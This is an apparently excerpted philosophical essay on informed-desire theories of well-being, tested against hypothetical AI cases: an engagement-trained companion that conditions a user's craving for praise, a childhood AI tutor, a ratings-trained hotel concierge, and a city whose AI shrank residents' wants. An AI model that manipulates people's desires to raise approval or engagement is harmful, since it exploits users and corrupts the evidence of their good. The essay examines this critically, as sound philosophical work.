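Suppose Ruth, a schoolteacher, has talked to an AI companion every evening for two years. She describes her lessons, and it praises her. She now wants the praise for its own sake, whether or not it helps her sleep or teach. The company trained the companion to keep users coming back, and warm praise turned out to do this well.

Conditioning can easily explain Ruth's desire. She enjoyed praise from parents and teachers long before she had the app. The companion's messages read much like theirs, so she came to like them too, and some 700 pleasant evenings strengthened that liking. Although a company produced the desire for its own purposes, it isn't one of Brandt's artificially aroused desires. People acquire those without experiencing the thing they desire, and Ruth has spent most of her evenings with the companion since she downloaded the app.

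To put the desire through the procedure, she first collects the facts. Published research shows that leading models affirm what users have done much more readily than people do. She also gathers evidence that anyone could check by describing a disastrous lesson to the companion, then a good one. It praises her handling of both. Every evening for the next few weeks, she pictures the two replies side by side as she reaches for her phone. Nobody tells her that the habit is pathetic, and she doesn't reward herself for skipping a night.

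If her desire depends on the resemblance to human praise, it will probably fade. The companion praises almost every lesson, while a colleague who admires one might have been unimpressed. With each reminder, the two kinds of praise seem less alike to her, until the companion's messages read like an automatic reply. In that case, her desire was irrational by Brandt's standard, and her high ratings of the app are poor evidence that it did her any good.

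Ruth's desire for the messages may fade only in part. Perhaps she stops treating them as a judgment on her teaching but still likes to end the day with a few kind words. In Brandt's view, a desire is irrational only to the extent that the reminders would reduce it, so the part of Ruth's desire that remains is rational. This seems sensible, since people enjoy love songs while knowing that the singer has never met them.

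Suppose instead that an AI tutor began praising Ruth many times a day when she was three, before she could tell a machine from a person, and that little else in those years was as pleasant. At thirty, she knows all the same facts and pictures them just as clearly, but she wants the praise as much as ever. Brandt noted that some desires may resist every attempt to extinguish them because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational".

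So an engineered desire can survive because the person has taken in the facts and is content with the thing as it is, or because the conditioning went too deep for facts to reach. Brandt gives the same verdict in both cases. A developer who wanted people's approval to survive Brandt's procedure would therefore have reason to condition them thoroughly from early childhood. In the contented city, where an AI has done the tutoring for twenty years, the desires of residents who grew up with it would pass most easily.

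### Desires that facts cannot reach

Sennett considers this a serious mistake in the theory. His examples are a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If no amount of reflection would change what they want, their desires are rational by Brandt's definition, although most people would consider them model cases of irrationality. Sennett rejects the reply that such people can't have fully appreciated the facts. He argues that it is speculation at best, and at worst assumes what Brandt has to prove.

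Brandt could give a better reply. Even if the alcoholic's craving is rational, drinking could still be the wrong choice for him all things considered, because he presumably also wants his family back and wants to go on living, and those desires would survive reflection too. This reply works for the alcoholic because he still has other desires that can outweigh the craving. It helps much less with the Ruth with the AI tutor, who may never have learned to care much about anyone else's opinion, and in the case of the contented city it has the same weakness as Heathwood's reply about the cherry pie.

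Another response is to make the procedure stronger. Sennett cites the philosopher Norman Daniels, who complained that Brandt allows no help from an expert therapist, drugs, or rewards and punishments, and who suggested using more powerful techniques on "clearly mistaken desires". But someone would first have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken, which is what the procedure was supposed to determine. The suggestion is alarming when applied to AI, because a system allowed to condition people out of desires it classed as mistaken would have more power over their wants than the companion app had.

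### Facts that destroy too much

Brandt worried more about the opposite problem. If people acquire nearly all their desires by association, what a person now likes will always differ somewhat from what originally made him like it, and he could in theory weaken any liking by dwelling on the difference. Piper quotes Brandt's list of what would likely be lost this way, which includes a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness.

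Brandt's solution was to call a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it". Piper answers that this distinguishes nothing, because what would happen under conditions nobody has set up is just another thing we can conceive of. That seems too quick, since conditioning theory may allow that a man could stop loving his mother by reflecting that she is not the same thing as warm milk, even if he would in fact go on loving her however often he tried it. Piper's stronger objection is that if the test is what the reminders really do to a desire, we can't declare the desire rational or irrational until we have seen the result. Ruth can try the experiment on herself in a few weeks, but a company deciding what to build for millions of users would have to guess.

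Even if Brandt is right that the desires in the mother and carol examples would survive cognitive psychotherapy, other harmless desires may not. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard pointed out that vividly imagining facts can put people off things there is nothing wrong with wanting. Someone who vividly imagined what goes on inside other people's digestive tracts might lose all desire to eat in company. These facts are publicly available, so by Brandt's definition this person's wish to have dinner with friends would be irrational.

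It would be natural to reply that digestion has nothing to do with the pleasures of dinner. Brandt can't say this, because he counts information as relevant whenever it affects the desire, and this information plainly does. He can appeal to repetition instead. Medical students often find their first dissection revolting and are eating lunch as usual by the end of term, so the disgust may be a passing effect that a longer course of reflection would cure. This is a good reply for people who get used to such thoughts. For those who never do, Brandt would have to accept the verdict and add that "irrational" here is a technical label, and that he isn't telling anyone to stop having dinner with friends. But if people may safely ignore the label in this case, Ruth may wonder why she should take it seriously in hers. (Peter Railton's ideal advisor avoids the difficulty, since an advisor who has lost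 her own appetite can still wish her actual self a pleasant dinner.)

The procedure could also rid Ruth of the wrong desire. Her colleagues praise her partly out of politeness and partly because they hope for praise in return. If she dwells on that every day, she may stop wanting their compliments before she stops wanting the companion's.

### One set of facts, many descriptions

Velleman (1988) argued in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that people can represent the same facts in many different ways, and that the choice of representation can affect what they end up wanting. If so, it is less clear what it means to represent a fact vividly.

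Ruth, for example, can picture her companion as a program choosing the words most likely to bring her back tomorrow. She can also picture the enormous number of letters and conversations it learned to write from, many of them between people comforting one another. Both pictures are accurate and free of value words, and she can make both as vivid as she likes. A month with the first may leave her feeling foolish for wanting the praise, while a month with the second may lead her to find it moving. Brandt calls for an "ideally vivid" representation but doesn't specify which of these it is.

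Brandt could require Ruth to use every accurate representation, but then she needs to know how long to spend on each and in what order, and he admits that she can't hold them all in mind at once. He could instead count a desire as rational only if it survives whichever representation she uses. That would remove the arbitrariness but make Gibbard's problem worse, because almost anything people enjoy probably has some accurate description that would spoil it. The most promising reply is that the descriptions differ in content. The first mentions how the company trained the companion and the second mentions what its training text contained, so Ruth should consider both facts. This deals with some cases, but not those in which the same fact is presented as a statistic, a photograph or a story about a single user.

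Sennett questions whether vividness and repetition belong in the procedure. A person who has understood the evidence for a belief doesn't need to review it vividly and repeatedly. If Brandt excludes relaxation because it is not a matter of facts or logic, it is unclear why he keeps repetition. Several therapies that he might cite as evidence also combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because relaxed people take in information about their desires more readily. The success of these therapies therefore doesn't show that the facts would have worked alone.

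Brandt can defend vividness as a cure for weak imagination, as Sidgwick did, but repetition is harder to defend. He could say that a belief can change as soon as someone sees the evidence, while a desire built up over hundreds of evenings takes many evenings to undo. That may well be true, but it describes how conditioning wears off, which Piper complains Brandt confuses with reasoning. In her view, he can tell us which desires are psychologically healthy, but that doesn't tell us which are rational.

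### Does survival confer merit or reveal it?

Piper compares Brandt's view to that of John Stuart Mill, who held that the higher pleasures are those preferred by people acquainted with both kinds. On one reading of Mill, which Piper calls democratic, the majority's preference makes a pleasure higher. On the other, which she calls elite, experience enables the majority to recognise pleasures that were higher all along. She thinks Mill intended the elite reading. Similarly, surviving Brandt's procedure might give a desire merit, or it might reveal merit the desire already had.

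On Brandt's view, any desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy is rational, no matter what it is for or why it survives. Piper shows how little this demands, given Brandt's definition of relevance. Suppose someone wants to drink himself into oblivion, and what he has read in a medical journal about alcohol and the liver doesn't affect this desire. By definition, the information is then irrelevant to the desire, so nobody can accuse him of ignoring relevant facts. If no information affects the desire, it is rational. Brandt wanted a standard free of value judgments, and Piper concludes that he got one but, as a result, can't identify any desire as clearly rational.

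Brandt could reply that criticism by facts and logic can go no further, and that anyone who still thinks the drinker's desire is bad should admit to using some other standard. Harsanyi said something similar about the addict who considers everything and keeps the habit. But in Ruth's case, this would mean that the company that ran her AI tutor could make her desire for praise rational simply by conditioning her deeply enough.

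On the other reading, the company can't do this. A desire survives because the person sees that it is worth having, and survival is only a sign of that. If a taste that nobody planned survives weeks of unwelcome facts, that is some evidence that the person has good reason to keep it. Survival is very little evidence in Ruth's case, because the AI tutor conditioned her taste so deeply that it would have survived the procedure whether or not it was worth having.

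Piper notes that Brandt would have had to say much more about what makes the content of a desire rational, and how people can recognise it, to adopt this reading. Someone assessing Ruth's desire would need to know what is good or bad about a life spent wanting a machine's praise. Brandt designed his procedure so that nobody would have to answer such a question first.

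## Railton's ideal advisor

Brandt asked which of her desires Ruth would still have if she knew the facts, whereas Peter Railton asks which desires a fully informed Ruth would want her actual self to have. The answers can differ, because people can want something and wish that they didn't. An alcoholic might still crave drink after learning every fact about it, so the craving would count as rational for Brandt, but a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to be rid of it.

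### From A to A+

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an ordinary person, A, whose wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He imagines giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with all the facts about her body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and the laws of nature that bear on them. The result is A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings. She also has perfect instrumental rationality, so she never goes wrong in choosing means to her ends. We then ask A+ what she would want A to want, or to seek, if she were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

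Railton's other paper of that year, *Facts and Values* (1986), also concerns non-moral goodness, his term for what is good for a person as opposed to what is morally right. His account of moral rightness builds on non-moral goodness by counting everyone's interests equally. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes the definition from *Facts and Values*, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation with full, vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

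A+ knows far more than anyone who goes through Brandt's procedure, because she isn't limited to the public evidence of her own time. In the contented city, a resident's A+ would know what is in the developers' private records.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids, how quickly they would help, and that feeling better would ease the homesickness. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to drink them as if he did.

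This case is easy because Lonnie's aim stays the same: he wants to feel better, and Lonnie-Plus wants that for him too. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, questions whether full information and instrumental rationality allow A+ to revise A's ultimate ends. If they don't, we could apparently drop A+ and say that a person's good is whatever best fulfils his ultimate desires. A reader replied that learning a lot about the world might well change what someone ultimately wants, and the blogger reported that Railton had said much the same when asked.

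The verdict on the contented city depends largely on whether a resident's informed self keeps her ultimate desires. If she does, and those desires are now for pleasant chats and well-chosen videos, her best advice may be about finding better videos. Railton might accept that, since he allows that some people could have interests that others find philistine, and he would rather criticise such things as aesthetically poor than deny that they could be good for anyone. The informed resident can condemn the city only if she still has some older desire, or if the facts would give her a new one.

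Facts might also produce new desires in senseless ways. The blogger imagines that learning everything about snails happens to give people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. He thinks this would reveal a quirk of human psychology and give nobody a reason to start counting. The reader replied that there is little reason to expect people to be like that. Informed people would also know how oddly the desire had arisen, the reader added, and might have other desires that opposed it. That reply could help Ruth, whose informed self would know exactly how the company produced her taste for praise, though people who learn where a desire came from don't always want to lose it.

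### Why the question is about A's wants

Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the session times would be good for her, though her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look anything up. A person's good therefore can't be whatever her informed self wants for herself, or the filmgoer would gain nothing by checking. Railton makes the same point about information in general. A+ presumably wants no more of it, since she already has it all, but she might still want A to want some.

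Tastes raise the same problem. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has tried many good wines and now wants an expensive one. The actual self has a less educated palate and would not get enough pleasure from the bottle to justify the price. An AI that bought people what their informed selves would want for themselves would waste a good deal of their money.

### What makes the fluids good for Lonnie

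Railton compares wanting something to tasting it. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person and the circumstances in which he eats it. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis of the sweetness, and he thinks wants have one too, including the wants that A+ would have for A. In Lonnie's case, the reduction basis includes his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, what further dehydration would do to him, and which liquids he can get.

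These facts make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. They give him what Railton calls an objective interest in the fluids, and this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, "not the other way around". Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might put the chance of a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate at one fifth. She would be right because the chance is one fifth, and her opinion has no effect on the uranium. Thornton, in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, also stresses that real-world facts about A make the claims about A+ true.

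Railton contrasts Lonnie with Tad, another traveller in the same condition, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Unlike Lonnie, Tad perks up, because his wants match his interests. Even if Lonnie convinced himself that milk was just what he needed, he would still feel ill.

Anyone who treats informed approval as evidence must say what it is evidence of, and the reduction basis provides an answer. The facts in that basis can also be checked directly. For example, a doctor can test Lonnie for dehydration without consulting an imaginary Lonnie-Plus. If a company announced that the contented city's residents would endorse it if fully informed, critics could ask which facts about the residents supported this claim and then examine them.

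Checking the facts is not enough, though, because Railton identifies the reduction basis as the facts that A+ would use in deciding what to want for A. Without A+, we could not tell which facts about stomachs and liquids matter, or how much. Sobel lists Railton among the philosophers for whom informed preferences determine a person's good. Hardly anyone would dispute how Lonnie-Plus weighs the facts about dehydration, but two investigators could agree on every fact about a resident's tastes and abilities and still disagree about whether she, fully informed, would give up her evenings for a seat on the council. Railton only tentatively defends the idea that such questions have a definite answer.

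Since a person's tastes belong to the reduction basis, an AI that changes her tastes may change what is good for her as well as what she approves of. Railton accepts that interests can change, but says that past choices affect them only through their real effects, just as they affect a person's weight or income. He adds that something is good for a person at a particular time if it satisfies an interest whose reduction basis exists at that time.

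After twenty years, then, light entertainment may serve the city's residents better than it would have at the start. Their ability to acquire other tastes counts too, so a resident who could still come to love council work may have an interest in it that her ratings don't show. But if the system has destroyed that ability, an advisor who considers her as she is today may have no reason to recommend the council. The advisor's verdict would then omit the harm of destroying it. Railton notes that changing interests raise further questions but leaves them aside.

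### How satisfaction corrects wants

Railton thinks people can find out what is good for them without an ideal advisor. Through trial and error, their wants can move towards their interests, a process he calls the wants/interests mechanism. In the simplest cases, people keep the wants that they can satisfy and that make them feel better when satisfied.

Suppose Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk. Soon he feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he stops at a shop with a 7-Up sign and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within a few hours, so he buys more for the night, and he wakes up feeling much better. On later trips he looks for 7-Up, or something like it, whenever he feels similarly unwell. Eventually he wants clear fluids in such circumstances and is averse to milk, though he may never understand why. Lonnie learns by association, as in Brandt's theory, but here the learning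 corrects a want without any reflection on the facts.

Railton believes in the mechanism partly for evolutionary reasons. Humans act on wants more than on instincts, and a species whose members felt no better when they met their basic needs would not have lasted long. The mechanism can also work for less basic interests. A student who thinks he is cut out for mathematics may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and discover that philosophy suits him better. The mechanism becomes less reliable as the link between an interest and how a person feels becomes more indirect. Railton thinks people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

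If the mechanism works tolerably well, it supports relying on people's actual approval. Railton expects people ordinarily to judge their own interests better than outsiders can, other things being equal, and to improve with experience. For example, a traveller on her tenth trip who asks for mineral water is probably right to want it.

All this depends on a link between serving an interest and feeling better, which anyone who engineers satisfaction can break. Suppose Lonnie's hotel has an AI concierge that the owners train on guests' comfort ratings. It sends up the milk with an anti-nausea tablet and keeps him company by talking about home. Within an hour he feels better, although he is still dehydrated, and next time he will want the milk and the concierge. As with the 7-Up, the mechanism has strengthened the want that led to good feelings, but those feelings no longer depend on whether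 he got what he needed. Railton expected experience to improve people's judgment, but each further trip will strengthen Lonnie's mistaken want.

The concierge would probably fail, because a tablet can't hide dehydration for long. Neglecting a person's interest in governing herself causes no symptom as clear as fainting. A resident who no longer takes part in running her city may feel nothing in particular, especially if the system fills her evenings pleasantly.

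Railton knew that wants can go wrong in this way. He wrote that cultures pass on what earlier generations learned about their interests, but also create "a vast potential for the inculcation of wants at variance with interests". He discusses refined sugar, which people kept eating in growing amounts even in societies that recognised it as a health hazard. He thinks it is superficial to explain this only by people's liking for the taste, and that a better explanation would include how sugar affects the body and how production and demand grew together.

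A+ already has the facts, so she doesn't need the mechanism. But A+ is imaginary, and anyone estimating her verdict has to learn what suits people largely from how they felt about things they tried. Engineered satisfaction therefore makes both the ratings and the evidence about informed approval unreliable. Better evidence might come from people the system never reached, or from measurements that don't depend on mood, such as a blood test in Lonnie's case.

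### Railton's warning about measurement

In a footnote, Railton warns that giving someone complete information and greater mental powers may change her psychology, and with it the interests his method is meant to discover. When A+ considers what she would want in A's place, she may be unable to put her own new desires aside. Ordinary surveys have a milder form of this problem, because people tend to express different preferences after reflecting on them. Railton concludes that we need a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement disturbs the thing measured, though he doesn't think the problem justifies scepticism about interests. He also thinks we should be cautious about claims that ignore such interference.

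A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, but a physicist can correct the reading because she knows how heat flows. Nobody can calculate how a resident of the contented city would change if she had complete knowledge of every life open to her. If her informed self found the city unbearable, the city might be at fault, or perhaps anyone who had vividly imagined a thousand lives would find an ordinary one dull.

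*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a case in which the interference ruins the verdict. A's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he once was, and he would rather die than let that happen. His A+ may share this desire. But A+ is vastly more intelligent than A, so when he imagines being in A's condition, he imagines a catastrophic decline and wants to die. A hasn't declined, and he plainly has no interest in dying.

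The post credits two repairs to Liz Harman. The first ties the desire to A's actual circumstances, so that A+ wants only to be no less intelligent than A is now. The second asks A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. A reader objected that the second repair is ill-defined, because A+ would have to use his superior knowledge while supposing that he lacks it. But people often do something similar, as when a teacher who knows a subject thoroughly works out which book a beginner should read first.

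Even with these repairs, A+ needs some standard for adjusting her wants to A's situation, and Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't supply one. If an informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we would suspect her of wanting her actual self to suffer. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account was meant to explain what "good for someone" means.

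The wording of *Moral Realism* suggests a partial answer. A+ considers what she would want if she were in A's place, where she would have to do the hard work herself, so she has an ordinary motive to choose well. But this doesn't settle which of her new attitudes she should bring with her. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now thinks it desirable for his actual self to convert too, but his actual self could reasonably refuse.

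### Zhuang's objection about intrinsic interests

Clear fluids are good for Lonnie as a means to health. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account has trouble with intrinsic interests, which are good for a person without reference to any further interest. In his example, David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is intrinsically good for David, though not for everyone. His informed self would then want him to want to go to the festival. Zhuang asks how anyone else could tell, and finds every answer open to Railton unsatisfactory.

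Zhuang argues that if only the informed David can tell, David's good rests on an unexplained personal desire. Music would be good for David because he thinks so, which would make the account circular.

David is already a music fan, so perhaps we can tell what is good for him from his present state. But this wouldn't work for people who have never listened to music and would love it if they did. Explaining what is good for David by his present desires also makes it depend on his state of mind, and Railton wanted values to be independent facts.

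We might instead predict that David would become a fan once he was fully informed. Zhuang replies that the actual David may have no feeling for music, in which case it is unclear why his informed self's enthusiasm gives him any reason to go.

The best reply starts by separating what is good for David from what anyone knows about it. Railton calls a fact independent if it holds whether or not we believe it, or even have good reason to. If nobody else can tell what the informed David would want, we are ignorant of something about David. It doesn't follow that his opinion makes music good for him, any more than our ignorance about a piece of uranium makes its decay a matter of opinion. Zhuang's conclusion is compatible with this reply, since he allows that independent natural facts about a person might determine what is good for him even if we can't find out what his informed self would choose.

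Railton also does not need David's good to be independent of David's mind. He says that value exists only because humans do. Whether a live orchestra would move David is a fact about his psychology, but he can be wrong about it, just as he can be wrong about his weight. If David has no feeling for music yet but could come to love it, that capacity is already a fact about his psychology, and his informed self can take it into account, just as Lonnie-Plus considers Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes. If he could never enjoy music, an informed self who imagined being in his place would presumably not want him to go to the festival.

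This doesn't fully answer Zhuang's question about reasons. Railton thinks that if someone learned that his informed self would want him to want something, he would normally be reassured that it was good for him. But Railton admits that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires the person to adjust his desires accordingly. David might learn what his informed self would want and not care. Railton also holds that a person's good must be able to engage her, and Connie Rosati uses this requirement to argue against accounts like his.

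The reply also doesn't help someone who has to find out what David's informed self would want. Zhuang argues that Lonnie's case seems easy only because most people share his interest in health, so they guess correctly what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. Railton likewise expects people to agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, as in their basic motives. An AI could probably predict that the informed residents of the contented city would want clean water, but predicting whether a particular resident would want the council back is much more like predicting whether David would enjoy the festival.

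## Whether desires should be idealised at all

Predicting what an informed resident would want is worthwhile only if her informed wants have an authority that her actual wants lack. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that most philosophers who rely on informed desires can't explain where this authority comes from. Anyone persuaded by him can either count the desires people actually have or accept that some things are good for people regardless of what they want.

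### Enoch's challenge

Enoch's argument centres on a comparison with a watch, which needs a charged battery only because there is a correct time for it to match. Someone who thinks things are good for people because they desire them can't explain idealisation in the same way. On this view, there is no independent fact about a person's good for better-informed desires to match, so it is unclear what the information improves. Yet counting people's actual desires without idealising them seems to give absurd results, such as that a thirsty man benefits from drinking a glass of bleach that he mistakes for water.

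Sobel goes through the other reasons for idealising that Enoch considered. One is that informed desires give the right verdicts. Enoch replied that philosophers could in principle devise many theories that give the right verdicts, so a good theory needs something more in its favour. Another reason, which David Lewis suggested, appeals to ordinary practice. A woman who is unsure whether to move to the country may spend a month there first, and she will trust her desire more afterwards. Enoch agreed that people do this, but thought they do it because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is already a fact about what is good and that experience helps them see it.

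Enoch conceded that his argument does not apply to theories that set out to revise the ordinary notion of value. A philosopher can admit that ordinary talk of value assumes independent values, reject that assumption, and offer a revised notion that keeps whatever is worth keeping. Brandt openly presented his definition of "good" as a reform, and Sobel thinks Railton's account is similar in this respect. Enoch's stated conclusion therefore does not apply to the two most developed full-information accounts, though their defenders still have to show that the revised notion is worth adopting.

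### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best reason for idealising. Sobel imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her clear her palate between flavours, check that she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first spoonful. They do this to make sure she knows how each ice cream really tastes to her. They can take these precautions without knowing which flavour will win or assuming that one flavour is the right one to like.

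On Sobel's account, idealisation is meant to make a person's desires respond to what an option would really be like for her if she had to live with it. This is an independent fact that she can get wrong, but it is not an evaluative one. If she has imagined the option wrongly, there is a sense in which she wants the imagined thing and not the real one. People acknowledge this when they get something and say they didn't really want it. Someone who already believes that desires make things good therefore has a reason, within that view, to give special weight to desires that respond to the thing as it is.

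Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thought they were, because a person's good has to engage her as she actually is. But a visitor who asks local people to recommend a restaurant regards the desire she will form on hearing the answer as her own. And if every actual desire had authority, so would the desires a person disowns, which are hardly the best link between her and her good.

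This is a good answer to the charge that idealisers have no reason at all, but the reason supports less idealisation than they usually want. The ice cream taster was presumably already looking for a flavour she would enjoy, so the test only helps her get it. Sobel replies to this point, which a referee raised, that it isn't Enoch's complaint, since Enoch would object even to a theory that used information only to find means to fixed ends. Sobel may be right about Enoch, but his reply doesn't show that information should be allowed to change the ends.

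Two examples from Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* help show where Sobel's reason for idealising desires stops applying. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Learning the truth about the puppy would be enough to correct him. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress her friend. She may have no false beliefs about the cause itself. She is missing a fact about her own motives, and Sobel's reason does not obviously require her to know it.

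In the contented city, what it is like to argue a budget through a council is a fact about an option, so by Sobel's reasoning the residents' informed selves would know it vividly. The fact that the training shrank the residents' wants is about where their desires came from. When the residents vote on whether to keep the system, Sobel could treat this as a fact about the option too, because they are deciding whether to go on living under something that manages what they want. It is harder to say the same about one resident's taste for short videos, because the videos are just as she believes them to be.

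Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't give the person an accurate forecast. Enoch rejects Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Keeping actual desires

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, denies that counting actual desires leads to absurd results. He holds that satisfying the desire for the cherry pie is good in itself but bad overall. Some readers will feel that satisfying an ignorant desire isn't good even in itself. To test this, he describes a thirsty man beside a polluted river and compares two short stretches of his life, both ending before the pollution could make him ill. In one he drinks, and in the other he spends his last few minutes parched and longing for water. The first stretch seems better. If so, the only thing wrong with satisfying the desire is what happens afterwards.

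Heathwood also requires that the person still want the thing while he is getting it. This requirement handles many disappointments without idealisation. A man watching late-night infomercials may badly want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair but no longer want it when it arrives, in which case getting it does him no good. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature, brought in to solve whatever problem comes up. One such problem is that people change. If a man now wants to play pushpin for the rest of his life but will later want poetry instead, giving him permanent pushpin does not benefit him. Some philosophers hope that informed desires would stay constant, but Heathwood sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing his mind about what he wants for its own sake.

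Eden Lin, in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize*, deals with desires that people lack through ignorance, such as Sobel's missing desire for pineapple. Lin's approach is to look at the situation in which Sobel eats the pineapple and ask what his attitude is there. In that situation he loves it, so eating it is good for him, and nobody has to consult an informed version of him who never existed. (Lin is making a case on behalf of desire theorists here. He also wrote a paper called *Against Welfare Subjectivism*.)

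Together, these replies answer much of the argument for idealising desires that appeals to ordinary ignorance. They would also simplify an AI developer's work, because the developer would have to forecast how people will feel about an outcome once they have it but would not need to simulate anyone's perfectly informed self. The practical advantages of actual approval also count against idealising.

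Heathwood's theory is less convincing when someone has installed the desires. The Ruth whom an AI tutor conditioned as a small child still wants its praise when it comes, and she has few other strong desires that the praise could frustrate. The theory therefore implies that she is doing well, and Heathwood accepts this kind of result. He holds that if the man with the haircutting vacuum cleaner is glad to see it and stays glad, the purchase benefits him, because an objectionable origin is not enough on its own to make a desire defective. Heathwood calls this the anti-paternalist verdict. It is quite persuasive about a household gadget, but less so about Ruth.

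He can also appeal to his view that something is bad for a person overall if she would have been better off without it. We can therefore compare Ruth's life with the life she would have led if the company had never sold her parents the tutor. The theory adds up the strength of satisfied desires and subtracts the strength of frustrated ones. Suppose that in one year an unconditioned Ruth would have had 100 desires of strength 5, with 60 satisfied and 40 frustrated. Her total would be 300 − 200 = 100. If the conditioned Ruth has only 15 desires of that strength, all for praise and all satisfied, her total is 75, and the tutor has harmed her. But if she has 100 such desires, her total is 500, and the tutor has greatly benefited her.

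A company that understood this would install many desires. Summing desire satisfaction has the same weakness as real-time reward, which favoured converting Bob. Derek Parfit's case of drug addiction is probably the closest example to Ruth's in the philosophical literature. Heathwood mentions it in a footnote but does not discuss it.

Heathwood offers a partial filter in a later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). He distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that only the second bears on how well a person's life goes. If an app left Ruth checking her phone every few minutes without finding anything there appealing, those urges would not count, however reliably the app satisfied them. This would exclude much of what people complain about in products designed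 to hold their attention, but not Ruth's desire for praise, because the tutor made her genuinely like praise.

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, adaptive preferences, in which people who live under oppression come to want only what they can get. Many desire theorists idealise partly to avoid counting such people as well off. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues against using idealised conditions, of autonomy or anything else, to erase or replace these attitudes. This argument has some merit. If a poor woman has learned to take pleasure in the few things within her reach, an official who discounts that pleasure because of its origin does nothing about her poverty and belittles what she has.

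One can say all that about a resident of the contented city and still object to what the developers did. She may be doing well by her own standards, and someone who wants to help her today should probably begin with what she now wants. But the developers were choosing, through the training, which desires people would have, and a theory that adds up satisfied desires favours strong desires that are easy to satisfy. Heathwood designed his theory to measure how well a life goes. It may do that tolerably and still be a poor guide for anyone with the power to decide what people want.

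### Goods that nobody has to approve

The other alternative is to accept that there is an independent good for our desires to track. According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they would approve of them. A typical list includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and some control over one's own life. Shemmer reports James Griffin's view that it is only reasonable to desire what is good, so our desires should follow the good rather than determine it. Shemmer adds that philosophers have tried and failed many times to find an independent notion of the good, and that despair over these failures led major figures from Hobbes onwards to define the good by desire.

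According to an objective-list theory, the residents of the contented city lack important goods because they have no say in how their city runs and achieve very little. Their unanimous vote does not affect this assessment, and nobody needs to estimate what they would say if they were informed. An AI system could raise any measure of actual approval by changing what the residents want, but it could not improve this assessment that way.

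The disagreement with desire theories is sharpest over Rawls's example of a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Most objective list theorists would say that he leads a poor life even if he counts grass all day. Rawls accepted that, on his own theory, counting grass really was the man's good. Heathwood argues that some desires critics call defective are not defective in the relevant way, because satisfying them does benefit the person. A defender of this view can agree that counting grass is pointless and wastes the man's talents, but deny that it is bad *for him*.

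The usual objection to objective lists is that a person may not care about the goods on them. Suppose the residents hold an election again, and a man who always found meetings tedious wins a council seat. He attends for twenty years and never comes to care about any of it. If self-government is on the list, his life has gone better in this respect, though he doesn't feel he has gained anything. Railton wanted to avoid any account of a person's good that was "intolerably alienating" in this way. Connie Rosati makes a related objection to ideal advisors.

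Objective list theorists can reply that a person's indifference is sometimes part of the harm done to her. Someone with severe depression may feel nothing for her friends, but few people would conclude that friendship has stopped being good for her. Similarly, if the AI system wore away the residents' interest in governing themselves, it would be strange if that made self-government worthless to them. This reply is strong wherever something has impaired a person's capacity to care, but it doesn't help with the bored councillor, who has no such impairment and just dislikes meetings.

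Hybrid theories try to accommodate both sides by holding that a person benefits only when she has something on the list and also wants it. The councillor then gains nothing from his seat, and the residents gain nothing from idle videos, assuming those are not on the list. Critics object that such a theory gives the wrong answer about people whose desires are missing, like the woman with depression. A hybrid theory also solves only part of the old problem. The system could not make the videos valuable by making people want them, but it could still make a council useless to the residents by destroying their wish for one.

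### A floor for AI systems

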